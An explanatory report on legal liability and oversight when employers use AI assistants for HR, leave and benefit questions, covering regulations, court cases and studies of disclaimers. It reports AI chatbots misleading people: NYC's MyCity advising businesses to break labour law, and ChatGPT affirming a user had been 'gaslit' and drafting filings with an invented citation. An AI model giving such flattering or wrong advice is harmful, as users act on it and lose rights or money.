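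American federal agencies follow a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21. It treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as whether someone can receive a government benefit. Agencies had until April 2026 to introduce minimum safeguards for these uses, including trained human oversight and, where appropriate, timely human review for people who want to appeal. A chatbot that explains benefit rules would normally not count as high-impact. The memorandum doesn't bind private employers.

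No general federal law requires private employers to have a person review an assistant's answers about leave. In a 2024 bulletin on AI, the Labor Department warned about the risks and advised employers to keep responsible human oversight when they use automated systems to administer FMLA leave. The bulletin was guidance and created no new duty. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, so the bulletin's standing is doubtful and employers shouldn't treat it as current policy. The FMLA duties it described still apply because they come from the act and its regulations.

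Under the Labor Department's claims regulation for ERISA benefit plans, someone whose health or disability claim is refused can appeal to a named fiduciary, a person or body legally responsible for the plan. Whoever decides the appeal can't be the person who made the first decision or that person's subordinate, and can't defer to the first decision. If the refusal was based on a medical judgement, the fiduciary must consult a suitable health professional.

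These protections apply only once someone files a claim, and a casual question about what the plan covers doesn't count as one. If the assistant wrongly tells an employee that her disability cover excludes complications of pregnancy, she can't appeal because she hasn't filed a claim. A simple safeguard is for the assistant to include instructions for filing a claim with any doubtful answer about coverage, because the plan has to decide the question properly if the employee files.

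### What AI providers require of their customers

The companies that supply the models also set conditions, which can apply more broadly than the laws because they cover some kinds of advice as well as decisions.

Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 sets extra requirements for several high-risk uses, including legal guidance, insurance coverage and employment decisions. When the AI gives advice or recommendations that directly affect individuals in these fields, a qualified professional must review the output before it goes out, and Anthropic's customer must disclose that it used AI. Anthropic explained at the time that the requirements apply to consumer-facing uses and not to dealings between businesses. It is unclear whether they cover an employer's internal assistant, because employees aren't the employer's customers but are individuals who will act on what they read. The requirements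 more clearly cover a public advice service.

OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits customers from providing tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. It also prohibits them from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including employment, insurance, legal matters and essential government services.

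An HR officer doesn't need a law licence to tell an employee whether she has worked enough hours for FMLA leave, so an assistant that does the same is probably within OpenAI's terms. The question "Can I dismiss someone who insists on leave before 12 months?" is closer to a request for legal advice. Copilot's reply in DMEC's handout kept to general principles, which is easier to defend under such terms than a yes or no.

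Both companies revise their policies, so an employer should check the version its contract now incorporates. An employer that buys an assistant from a software vendor may instead be subject to the vendor's terms, which can pass these conditions on or add others. An employee usually can't enforce a contract between her employer and an AI company. But the AI company can suspend a customer that breaks the terms, and the employee's lawyer could cite those terms as evidence that the employer knew a professional should have checked the answer.

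### DMEC's proposal and the objections to mandates

DMEC, the association of leave and disability managers whose handout supplied the pregnant worker's question, wants states to set rules for AI in this field. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Workplace Leave and Accommodation Management* is dated November 2025, and DMEC released it on 25 February 2026, according to BriefGlance's *AI in HR* (2026). The DMEC document cites a 2025 DMEC study that found little or no regulation of AI in leave administration, benefits or claims processing.

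The brief's conclusion mentions human review of high-risk decisions, but its detailed recommendations are milder. It suggests that policymakers encourage periodic human review, require review when someone contests a leave decision, and establish clear ways to challenge such decisions. It also recommends annual audits and says that constant oversight "may not be possible or practical". These recommendations are weaker than BriefGlance's account of the brief, which is that it calls for a person to review any high-risk decision, such as a refusal of leave. They are also weaker than the position of Bryon Bass, DMEC's chief executive, who opposed any denial of leave without a human check.

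A right to challenge decisions doesn't help someone who relied on the assistant's answer and never applied. Periodic review could find that person's case, but only if reviewers sampled conversations as well as formal decisions.

One of the brief's examples does deal with information. As DMEC describes it, a 2025 Montana law requires state and local government bodies to add a disclosure to AI-generated material that no qualified person has reviewed. The rule is easy to follow because an agency can either have a person check the material or label it. But a wrong answer about benefits can therefore lawfully reach a claimant if it is labeled.

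Business groups object to the cost and timing of stricter rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce criticized Colorado's draft rules in an October letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). Colorado has not published a quantitative estimate of compliance costs, and the final rules will appear shortly before they take effect on 1 January. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months to comply after publication, a grace period or staged deadlines. It also considers the draft's requirements for human review more prescriptive than the act's. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, warned that the act's broad wording could disrupt routine employment operations, and it prefers a threshold closer to California's.

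Crenshaw objects that Colorado's October draft rules could discourage human review. Under the draft, Colorado would presume that an AI output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. Suppose an HR specialist reads the assistant's draft refusal, checks the employee's start date and payroll records herself, and reaches the same conclusion. The presumption would apply to her as it would to a colleague who approved the draft unread. Crenshaw argues that this penalises accurate tools and gives employers less reason to pay for a careful reviewer.

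The objection has some force, but the presumption is useful because outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer agreed independently or deferred, and only the employer has records that could show which. The draft lets an employer rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. The specialist would need to note which records she checked, which should take a minute or two. That is little work for each case, though an employer with thousands of cases would notice it.

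The October draft also lets employers rebut the presumption by pointing to a fixed cut-off that they apply consistently. Crenshaw wants to exclude simple threshold checks from the act altogether, because they involve no discretion. The 12-month rule shows why that would be risky. Software can correctly compare a start date with the threshold and still produce the wrong outcome for the pregnant worker, because the PWFA may entitle her to time off anyway.

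In comments filed for the same October hearing, the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay instead urged Colorado to strengthen the rules.

Delay is a more serious objection to requiring a person to approve every answer, which none of the laws described here does. Employees with simple questions would wait longer and gain nothing, and urgent cases would sit in the same queue as requests for a holiday balance. A narrower rule, requiring a person to review the case before anyone tells an employee that she doesn't qualify, would not slow most answers. It would also have caught the pregnant worker's case before she gave up, whereas Colorado's review on request might not have.

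## Who is liable for a wrong or late answer?

An organisation that complies with every law on automated decisions can still be liable for a wrong answer, because courts can grant relief for bad information as well as bad decisions. No American court appears to have ruled yet on whether an employer is liable for what its AI assistant told an employee. The best available guide is the decades of cases in which employees sued over wrong answers from HR staff, call centres and handbooks.

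### When an employer speaks for its benefit plan

ERISA requires fiduciaries, the people or companies with discretion over how a benefit plan runs, to act prudently and solely in the members' interest. Many employers run their own plans, so they are fiduciaries when they administer the health plan and ordinary businesses when they set pay. In *Varity Corp. v. Howe* (Breyer, 1996), the US Supreme Court had to decide which role a company was acting in when it misled its staff.

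Varity wanted to get rid of loss-making divisions and its obligation to provide the medical benefits it had promised their employees. It moved the divisions into a new company, Massey Combines, which was insolvent from the start. In 1986 Varity called the employees to a half-hour meeting, showed them a short video and handed out a comparison of the old and new benefits. Varity's message was that their benefits would be safe if they transferred, and about 1,500 agreed. The new company was in receivership by the end of its second year, and the employees who had transferred lost their non-pension benefits.

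The Court rejected Varity's argument that it had spoken only as an employer. The employees knew that the company ran their plan, so they could reasonably think it was speaking in both roles, and the documents came from people with authority to speak for the plan. Deceiving members to save money breached the duty to act solely in their interest. The employees could also sue for relief for themselves, not just for the plan, and that relief included reinstatement in the old plan.

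An HR assistant blurs the roles of employer and plan administrator even more than Varity's meeting did, since employees ask about parking and the health plan in the same chat window. But Varity lied, whereas an assistant's wrong answer is usually a mistake.

### A $300 copayment and a $77,974 bill

Deborah Kenseth's case was about a mistake. In 2005 she needed surgery for complications of a stomach-stapling operation from 18 years earlier. Her plan's booklet told members who were unsure about cover to call customer service before treatment. When she called, the representative told her that the plan would pay for everything except $300. Kenseth didn't mention the old operation, and the representative didn't ask about one. The day after the surgery, her insurer, Dean Health Plan, refused to pay the bills, which came to $77,974, because the plan excluded surgery for morbid obesity and any services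 "related to" it.

*Kenseth v. Dean Health Plan, Inc* (Rovner, 2010) set out the law for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. A fiduciary isn't liable just because someone in the call centre makes a mistake, as long as the plan documents are clear and the fiduciary took reasonable care in choosing, training and supervising the staff who answer questions.

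Dean had arguably failed on both counts. An ordinary reader wouldn't have known that "related to" covered complications nearly two decades later, especially as Dean had paid for an earlier procedure to treat them. Dean had invited members to call but hadn't trained its staff to warn them that the answers weren't binding, and nobody told Kenseth how to get a binding answer. The court decided that these facts, if proved, could amount to a breach of fiduciary duty. It rejected her claim that Dean should be held to the representative's words, so her case depended on showing that Dean's process for answering questions was faulty.

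Other courts are less forgiving of honest mistakes. Rovner cites decisions of the Sixth and Ninth Circuits under which a careless misstatement can itself be a breach. A good process is therefore a stronger defence in the Seventh Circuit, which includes Chicago, than in the Sixth, which includes Detroit.

A literally correct answer can also be a breach. In a 1990 case that Rovner discusses, a man named Eddy learned that his employer was cancelling its group health cover days before he was due to have surgery. He called the insurer. The trial court found that he had asked whether he could "continue" the group cover, and "no" was the correct answer to that question. But he had a right to "convert" it to an individual policy, and nobody told him. The appeals court held that once he had explained his situation, the insurer had to tell him about his options, whichever verb he used, and that he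 "did not have a duty to try and try again".

Covington's *Fiduciaries May Be Responsible for Call Center Statements to Fill in Gaps* (2013) draws a similar lesson from *Killian v. Concert Health Plan*, a later Seventh Circuit case about emergency cancer surgery. If a caller's questions show that another fact would matter to her, the representative may have to volunteer it. AI assistants that answer only the question typed are badly suited to this duty.

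### A sound process for an assistant

No court appears to have applied *Kenseth* to software, but most of its reasoning carries over:

- The documents come first. If the booklet is ambiguous on a question that keeps coming up, the fiduciary is exposed to liability for wrong answers about it, so an employer should rewrite the booklet before it adjusts the assistant.
- Testing before launch and reading samples afterwards take the place of training and supervision. The employer should keep the results, since it may have to prove that it did both.
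- Members need a route to a decision that binds the plan, and the assistant has to tell them about it.
- The assistant should ask about facts that commonly change the answer. Rovner suggests that a prudent insurer might have trained its staff to mention them, though she didn't decide whether the law required it.

A judge could fairly expect more care from the owner of an AI assistant than from a call centre. Courts excuse a clerk's occasional slip because mistakes are inevitable in any organisation, but that slip affects only one caller. An assistant can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, and its owner can test it on the question beforehand at almost no expense.

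Another option is to send people to the documents. Rovner mentions an earlier case in which an employee asked HR about severance pay and was referred to the plan, which the court thought may have been the "safest answer". That would have been safe for Dean too, but not much use to Kenseth, because she would have found an exclusion that an ordinary reader couldn't interpret.

### Where the employee lives can decide whether she gets money

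Someone who sues under ERISA over her own loss from a fiduciary's breach can get only "appropriate equitable relief", and for years courts took this to rule out most compensation. In 2010 it looked as though Kenseth might prove a breach and still get nothing.

In a 2011 case against the insurer Cigna, the Supreme Court then indicated that courts could order a fiduciary to compensate a member for a loss, a remedy known as surcharge. *Kenseth v. Dean Health Plan, Inc* (Rovner, 2013) applied this to Kenseth's second appeal and allowed her to seek money if she proved both the breach and the harm. Harm was disputed because the trial judge thought she would have had the surgery anyway, but she had testified that she probably wouldn't have had it without cover. The appeals court sent the case back more than seven years after her phone call.

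Dean would have paid the hospital and doctors about $35,000 for the treatment, but they billed Kenseth more than twice that. A wrong answer about coverage can cost an employee much more than it saves the plan.

The appeals courts still disagree about surcharge. Five circuits have allowed it to some degree and two have not, according to Bloomberg Law's *SCOTUS Seeks Government View in Ruby Tuesday Benefits Suit* (2026). The Sixth Circuit rejected it in July 2025 (KKLP Marketing, *Sixth Circuit Joins Fourth Circuit in Rejecting Surcharge as Equitable Remedy*, 2025). That case concerned former managers at the restaurant chain Ruby Tuesday, who lost pension benefits when it went bankrupt.

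In its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026), the Department of Justice told the Supreme Court in August that the Sixth Circuit was wrong about surcharge. It still advised the Court not to take the case, because the managers belonged to an unusual type of plan that is exempt from ERISA's fiduciary rules.

The managers had also brought state-law claims, including negligence and breach of contract. The Sixth Circuit held that ERISA overrides those claims, and the Department of Justice agreed. An employee in Ohio or Virginia who got the same wrong answer as Kenseth could therefore lose tens of thousands of dollars and have no claim for compensation under federal or state law. Employers there face less legal risk from a wrong answer about benefits.

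### When an employer is held to its word on FMLA leave

Unpaid leave isn't an ERISA benefit, so other rules apply. A Labor Department regulation once made an employer's confirmation of FMLA eligibility binding even if the confirmation was wrong. Several appeals courts refused to enforce it because an agency can't extend a statute to people Congress left out, and the department dropped the regulation in 2008.

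Courts now rely on estoppel, a doctrine that stops someone from going back on a statement after another person has relied on it. An employee generally must show that her employer made a definite but false statement about her eligibility, that she reasonably relied on it, and that she ended up worse off.

In *Minard v. ITC Deltacom* (2006), a company approved an employee's leave for surgery, then found that it had too few staff near her workplace for the FMLA to apply, and dismissed her. The Fifth Circuit held that the company could lose the right to argue that she was ineligible if she had relied on the approval to her detriment. In *Dobrowski v. Jay Dee Contractors* (2009), the Sixth Circuit ruled against an employee on similar facts because he had arranged his surgery before the company confirmed his leave, and there was no evidence that he would have acted differently if it had told him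 he was ineligible.

*Tilley v. Kalamazoo County Road Commission* (2015) is the most worrying of these cases for anyone who runs an assistant. The employer's manual stated how many hours an employee had to work to qualify for FMLA leave but omitted the requirement of 50 employees within 75 miles. The Sixth Circuit let the employee's estoppel claim go ahead based on that text. An assistant can therefore create liability by omitting a condition, even if it only states a rule. An approved answer about FMLA eligibility should include every condition, or at least warn that there are others.

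If the assistant had told the pregnant worker, "Yes, you qualify," her position would resemble Dobrowski's, because her doctor had ordered bedrest and she would have stopped work whatever the answer. To win, she would need to show that a correct answer would have changed what she did, for example by leading her to ask for time off as an accommodation until her anniversary.

A mistaken "no" leads to a different claim, that the employer unlawfully interfered with the employee's FMLA rights. Under the regulations, interference includes discouraging someone from taking leave. In *Pereda v. Brookdale Senior Living Communities* (2012), the Eleventh Circuit decided that an employee who hasn't yet worked for 12 months is protected if she asks for leave that will start after she reaches that mark. The pregnant worker could use this argument for the part of her absence that falls after her anniversary.

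An employee who wins an FMLA case can recover lost pay and benefits with interest, and the court doubles the total unless the employer proves it acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds to think it was obeying the law. If the pregnant worker earned $1,000 a week and an unlawful dismissal left her out of work for 20 weeks, her lost pay would be $20,000 and the award $40,000, plus interest, benefits and her lawyer's fees.

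### When the right answer comes too late

A late answer does harm mainly when an option expires before it arrives. Rovner describes a case from 2000, *Bowerman v. Wal-Mart Stores*, in which an employee left her job for a month, learned that she was pregnant, and then returned. She could have bought temporary cover for the gap under COBRA, a federal law, but a benefits assistant told her she didn't need it. When the insurer began to reject her bills, she called its helpline, where an agent promised to "get this fixed". She could still have bought the cover retroactively, but neither the employer nor the insurer mentioned this until the deadline had passed. By then the insurer was treating her pregnancy as a pre-existing condition. The court found a breach of fiduciary duty.

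Compensation for delay alone is harder to get. In *Massachusetts Mutual Life Insurance Co. v. Russell* (1985), a plan stopped a woman's disability payments and paid them in full some months later. She sued over the harm the interruption caused. The Supreme Court refused her compensatory and punitive damages under the section of ERISA she relied on. According to the law journal article *Variety Corp. v. Howe*, the Court read that section as providing relief only to the plan itself. The later rulings on surcharge are based on a different section.

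Under the FMLA, an employer that misses a notice deadline is liable only for the harm this causes. In *Ragsdale v. Wolverine World Wide* (2002), an employee who had taken 30 weeks off argued that she was entitled to 12 more because her employer had never told her that her absence counted as FMLA leave. The Supreme Court ruled against her because the missing notice hadn't harmed her. A late answer would seriously harm the pregnant worker if she resigned while waiting for it.

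### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong answer comes from a Canadian small-claims tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him he could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on his ticket, but its reply linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied on time, but Air Canada refused the reduction. One of its employees later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

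Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated the chatbot's wrong answer as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer. The company argued that it couldn't be liable for what the chatbot told people. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission", and he held the company responsible for everything on its website. He also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 for the fares plus interest and fees.

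*Moffatt v. Air Canada* gives employers limited guidance because it doesn't bind other courts and Air Canada defended it poorly. The airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked and relied on contract terms that it never put in evidence. Hedley (2024), an academic lawyer, described the case on a mailing list as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Daly (2024) replied that an employee had represented the airline, and that parties before this tribunal generally appear without lawyers. Moffatt's conversation with the chatbot also took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have worked quite differently from today's assistants.

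Even against better legal arguments, a court would probably not let an employer blame the software, because the employer chose the assistant, gave it the handbook and told staff to use it. The other elements of a claim are more open to argument. American states differ on when careless statements create liability, and many limit it to information given in business dealings, which may not include an employer's answer about leave. If the question concerns a benefit plan, ERISA may override the state-law claim.

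### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* and the new bills

A more ambitious case arose from a dispute over disability benefits. Graciela Dela Torre, who National Law Review reports had carpal tunnel syndrome, settled her claim for long-term disability benefits with the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her that she couldn't reopen it. According to Nippon Life's complaint, she uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit", and ChatGPT answered that she had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 court filings, including one with an invented citation.

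Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Chicago in March 2026 for interfering with the settlement, assisting an abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence. It is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and doesn't practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). The case was still pending on 9 October, when Kalish summarised the arguments in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026). OpenAI argues that a program which predicts words can't have the knowledge or intent these claims require. Nippon Life replies that it is suing the company, not the program. It alleges that OpenAI intended the interference through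 the way it trained the model, and knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations.

Kalish also finds it odd that Nippon Life relied on an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals, when a newer one, from 1917, bars corporations from providing legal services and seems to fit the accusation. The case could fail for that reason without settling much about AI.

Even a clear ruling would help employers only indirectly, because OpenAI built a general chatbot and is being sued by an insurer that had to respond to the filings, not by the person who took the advice. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* is more useful to employers. It argues that the boundary between legal information and legal practice depends on what a system is built to do, not on its accuracy or disclaimers. An employer can act on this by building its assistant to state rules and send individual cases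 to HR, instead of letting it argue an employee's case and relying on a disclaimer.

When Nippon Life sued, New York was considering a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. An HR assistant that never presents itself as a lawyer or doctor would carry less risk of liability under such a law than a public legal chatbot.

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 take opposite approaches to developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers for defective AI systems much as they sue manufacturers for defective products. The RISE Act would shield developers from some lawsuits if they publish enough about how their systems work and a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the system to serve a client. The professional would then bear more of the liability.

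### Does human review lower liability?

Review helps most when a case depends on how careful the organisation was. *Kenseth* protects fiduciaries who supervise the people answering questions, and a reviewer's corrections to the assistant's drafts are good evidence of supervision. In an FMLA case, a reviewer's note that she checked the payroll and the regulations could persuade a judge not to double the award. The ADA and the PWFA go further, barring damages for failing to accommodate someone if the employer made a good-faith effort, in consultation with that person, to find a workable accommodation. An HR officer's call to a pregnant worker can provide evidence of that effort, though a paragraph sent by the assistant probably can't. Review also prevents some of the errors that could lead to a lawsuit.

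Human review of an assistant's answer probably adds little liability unless the reviewer is wrong. One argument against review is that it makes the answer the organisation's own. An HR officer who looks up a worker's hire date and confirms the worker's leave has made the kind of definite statement that estoppel requires, and the worker can more reasonably rely on the officer than on a chatbot. But this argument assumes that the employer could otherwise disown the answer, and Air Canada's experience suggests that it couldn't.

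Reviewers have reason to be careful because "employer" under the FMLA can include an individual who acts for the company. In *Graziadio v. Culinary Institute of America* (2016), the Second Circuit held that a jury could find an HR director personally liable for how she handled an employee's leave. Fear of liability may lead some reviewers to refuse or delay every doubtful case, which creates a different liability.

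A review record can help either side. In Kenseth's case, the insurer's representative couldn't remember the call, and the insurer had destroyed her handwritten notes after 30 days, so the main evidence was a brief computer entry and Kenseth's own account. An assistant's log preserves the exact words with or without review, and a review log adds who read them, when, and what that person knew.

A log of human review can be evidence of what the employer knew, which is damaging if someone in HR read about a worker's preeclampsia on Monday and her manager dismissed her on Thursday. A lawyer would use such a log the way Nippon Life used OpenAI's monitoring of Dela Torre's chats, to argue that the company knew about them. Avoiding review to stay ignorant is still a poor strategy, since an employer can also be liable for harassment that it should have known about.

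The worst record for an employer is one showing that reviewers approved answers without really checking them. If the log shows that a reviewer approved 200 drafts in an hour, she spent an average of 18 seconds on each. The employer's approval of the answer would then count against it, and it would have no evidence that it had taken care.

Delay is the most serious objection to human review. In *Bowerman*, a correct answer was useless because it came after the deadline, and a review queue can cause the same problem. A new parent with 30 days to add a baby to the health plan may ask on day 28. If review takes three working days, the answer will come too late to get the child covered. The assistant can avoid most of this risk by showing the deadline and the enrolment form immediately, while a person checks the rest of the answer.

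Human review probably lowers liability for answers that are likely to be wrong and hard to undo, as long as the reviewer can see the employee's records and replies before any deadline. For routine answers, it adds delay with little benefit. I base this on reasoning about the cases, because no study appears to have compared legal claims against employers with and without review.

### How the risk is divided

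Employees will normally sue their employer over leave, dismissal and accommodation, because the laws on these matters place the duties on the employer. The employer keeps those duties even if it buys the AI assistant from another company.

For a benefit plan, the defendant is whoever has discretion over the matter. That may be the employer, a committee or, as in Kenseth's case, an insurance company that decides claims. Responsibility is less clear when the employer's AI assistant answers a question that only the insurer can decide. The insurer can refuse the claim because it never promised anything, and the employer can argue that it doesn't decide claims. *Bowerman* suggests that either could still be liable, since the court criticised both the employer's benefits assistant and the insurer's agent. An employer can avoid much of this problem by agreeing with the insurer in advance which questions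 the AI assistant may answer and which text it should use.

A plan can also choose to honour a wrong answer. A witness in Kenseth's case testified that Dean had sometimes paid for treatment when its staff had given a member mistaken advice. Kenseth's treatment cost roughly $35,000, and paying for it might well have cost Dean less than a lawsuit that was still unresolved after more than five years.

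Software vendors' contracts commonly disclaim any guarantee that answers are accurate and cap the vendor's liability at a year's fees or a similar amount. A single bill like Kenseth's would exceed such a cap for an employer that pays $60,000 a year. Large customers can negotiate a higher cap or a promise that the vendor will reimburse them for certain claims. ERISA voids agreements that relieve a fiduciary of its responsibility, so a plan administrator stays liable to members whatever the vendor has promised. The administrator can recover the money from the vendor afterwards.

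Vendors may be directly liable to employees or applicants if their software makes decisions for the employer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued the company whose software had screened him. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that the discrimination claims could proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had given it the task of rejecting candidates. By the same reasoning, a vendor whose assistant only finds handbook pages is less likely to be liable than one whose assistant denies leave requests.

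Liability insurance may not fill the remaining gaps. Employment practices insurance usually covers claims by employees, and fiduciary insurance usually covers claims about benefit plans, but some insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI. In 2025, W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for several kinds of policy, including fiduciary, that would apply to almost any claim arising from the use of AI. Since January 2026, standard general liability forms in the United States have come with optional exclusions for generative AI. An employer should ask its insurer in writing whether it would treat an assistant's wrong answer as an ordinary HR mistake or as an excluded AI loss.

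Insurance made for AI also has gaps. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover for losses from chatbot errors, backed by Lloyd's underwriters, but it pays only if the system performs worse than the insurer expected when the policy began. If an assistant was 90% accurate then and still is, the employer bears any losses from the 10% of answers that are wrong.

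## What do disclaimers and refusals achieve?

An employer that doesn't want to pay for reviewers can put a warning on the assistant's answers or stop it from answering certain questions. Neither takes up anyone's time once the software is running. New York City tried both with a chatbot that answered business owners' questions about the law, and eventually switched it off.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

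New York City launched the chatbot in October 2023 as part of its MyCity project and promised business owners "trusted information" from the city's web pages. In March 2024 two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, found that the chatbot often advised business owners to break the law. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), it answered that businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers.

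The chatbot's page already carried a note that it "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". Within days of the investigation, the city added a stronger warning telling users to check answers against the links provided and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. The answers remained unreliable. When The Markup asked whether it could use the chatbot for professional business advice, the chatbot answered yes.

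The Associated Press ran its own test of the chatbot the day after The Markup described the new warning. The chatbot wrongly suggested that an employer could lawfully fire a worker who complained about sexual harassment, didn't disclose a pregnancy or refused to cut their dreadlocks (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*).

Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but kept it online, arguing that finding such problems is a normal part of introducing new technology. TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information* reports that the city's technology office defended the chatbot by pointing to the disclaimer.

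This defence works only for the person who reads the disclaimer. A business owner could have followed the links and found the right rule. But a worker the owner dismissed on the chatbot's advice would never have seen the warning, and the dismissal would still have been illegal. The same problem arises when an employer's AI assistant answers managers' questions about their staff.

The city later improved some answers, appeared to narrow the questions the chatbot would take, and made visitors accept its limitations before using it. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city hasn't given up on AI, though. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) describes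 pressure on the mayor both to expand its use and to restrict it.

### Do warnings change what people do?

A good warning would make employees reject wrong answers and still accept right ones. If it made them doubt every answer equally, they would lose as much by ignoring right answers as they gained by avoiding wrong ones. An experiment testing a warning therefore has to include both right and wrong answers.

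*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports an experiment with 400 people recruited online. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had arranged to be right or wrong at random, and answered again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem, because the AI might not know the full context.

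The reminder helped on the logic questions. When wrong advice conflicted with their own answer, people followed it 44% of the time with the reminder and 56% without it. They followed correct advice 71% of the time with the reminder and 66% without it, so they didn't become more suspicious of good advice. The first difference was borderline significant and the second could easily be chance, but the combined improvement was statistically significant. On the bean jars, the reminder didn't clearly improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

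Even the better result may overstate how much a disclaimer would help at work. The participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which gave them something to compare it with. The pregnant worker fears losing her job but has no considered view of the law. The participants also saw the reminder only four times. An employee who sees the same line under every answer about parking and payslips will probably stop reading it, a possibility Bo and colleagues raise.

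Two other experiments tested ChatGPT's standard warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info," and neither found an effect. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the other diagnosis. Students who saw the warning changed 15.9% of their diagnoses, compared with 15.3% for those who did not. Both groups rarely took the advice, so there was little reliance for the warning to reduce. The margin of error was also wide enough that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

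*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested whether warnings and corrections reduce the influence of a one-sided article about economics written by ChatGPT. In the first of two experiments, about 600 Americans read either this article or an unrelated one, then rated claims about economic policy. The misleading article shifted its readers' views, and adding ChatGPT's standard disclaimer made no significant difference. Participants who first read a longer explanation of why AI gets things wrong came to trust AI less in general, but the article still influenced them about as much. In the second experiment, correcting the article's content did reduce its influence.

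That last result suggests that people need to know what is wrong with an answer, not just that answers can be wrong. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, after reviewing 18 studies. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a particular AI system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study they helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. The evidence is limited, and most of it comes from areas such as medical questions, quizzes and shopping, not from employers' assistants.

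A specific warning for the pregnant worker might read, "This answer covers the FMLA only. Other laws may give you time off before you reach 12 months." HR can write it once and attach it to every answer about leave for someone with less than a year's service, so the software doesn't need to detect an error to show it. Employees would see it rarely, and unlike "Check important info", it would tell them what to check.

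Links to sources can also help. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested 308 people on factual questions and found that they relied less on wrong answers when given sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, so an employer that asks its assistant to explain its reasoning may make the assistant's errors more convincing.

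But a source helps only if it contains the missing fact. The pregnant worker needs the accommodation procedure, and a link to the maternity policy would only confirm the 12-month rule.

### When the label says "official"

An employer that warns people about its assistant usually also promotes it. MyCity offered "trusted information" while warning that its information might be harmful, and employees who open an assistant in their company's HR portal get a similarly mixed message. Jevin West, a misinformation researcher, told Offenhartz that people give government a different level of trust. Employees may likewise assume that HR has checked whatever appears under its name.

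Blanchard and colleagues think such promotion can suppress the doubt a disclaimer is meant to create, but they note that researchers have barely studied the effect of an organisation's branding. Spearing and colleagues' economics experiment gives some reason to think the effect may be small. One group read a passage praising AI's knowledge and safeguards before the article, and it raised neither their trust in AI nor the article's influence. However, a few lines about AI in general are a weak test of the effect of an employer's logo.

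Disclaimers may sometimes reassure people. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), some participants took a warning as a sign that the system was honest about its limits. The study was an exploratory survey of 52 mostly highly educated people, so it shows only that the reaction exists.

Microsoft's "Official Answer" badge marks text that people have written and approved. That is a good reason to trust the text, but it doesn't show that the text fits the question. If the software matches the pregnant worker's message to an approved paragraph about ordinary maternity leave, the badge will make an incomplete answer look final. An approved answer should therefore state whom it covers, for example "This applies if you have worked here for at least 12 months", so that readers can tell if it doesn't apply to them.

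### What is a disclaimer worth in court?

A disclaimer helps an organisation most when a claim depends on reasonable reliance, as claims for estoppel and negligent misrepresentation do. An employee who read "This is an estimate, and only the leave team can confirm your eligibility" will find it harder to prove that she reasonably treated the answer as final. But disclaimers have limits. The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* didn't expect a customer to check the chatbot's answer against the rest of the website.

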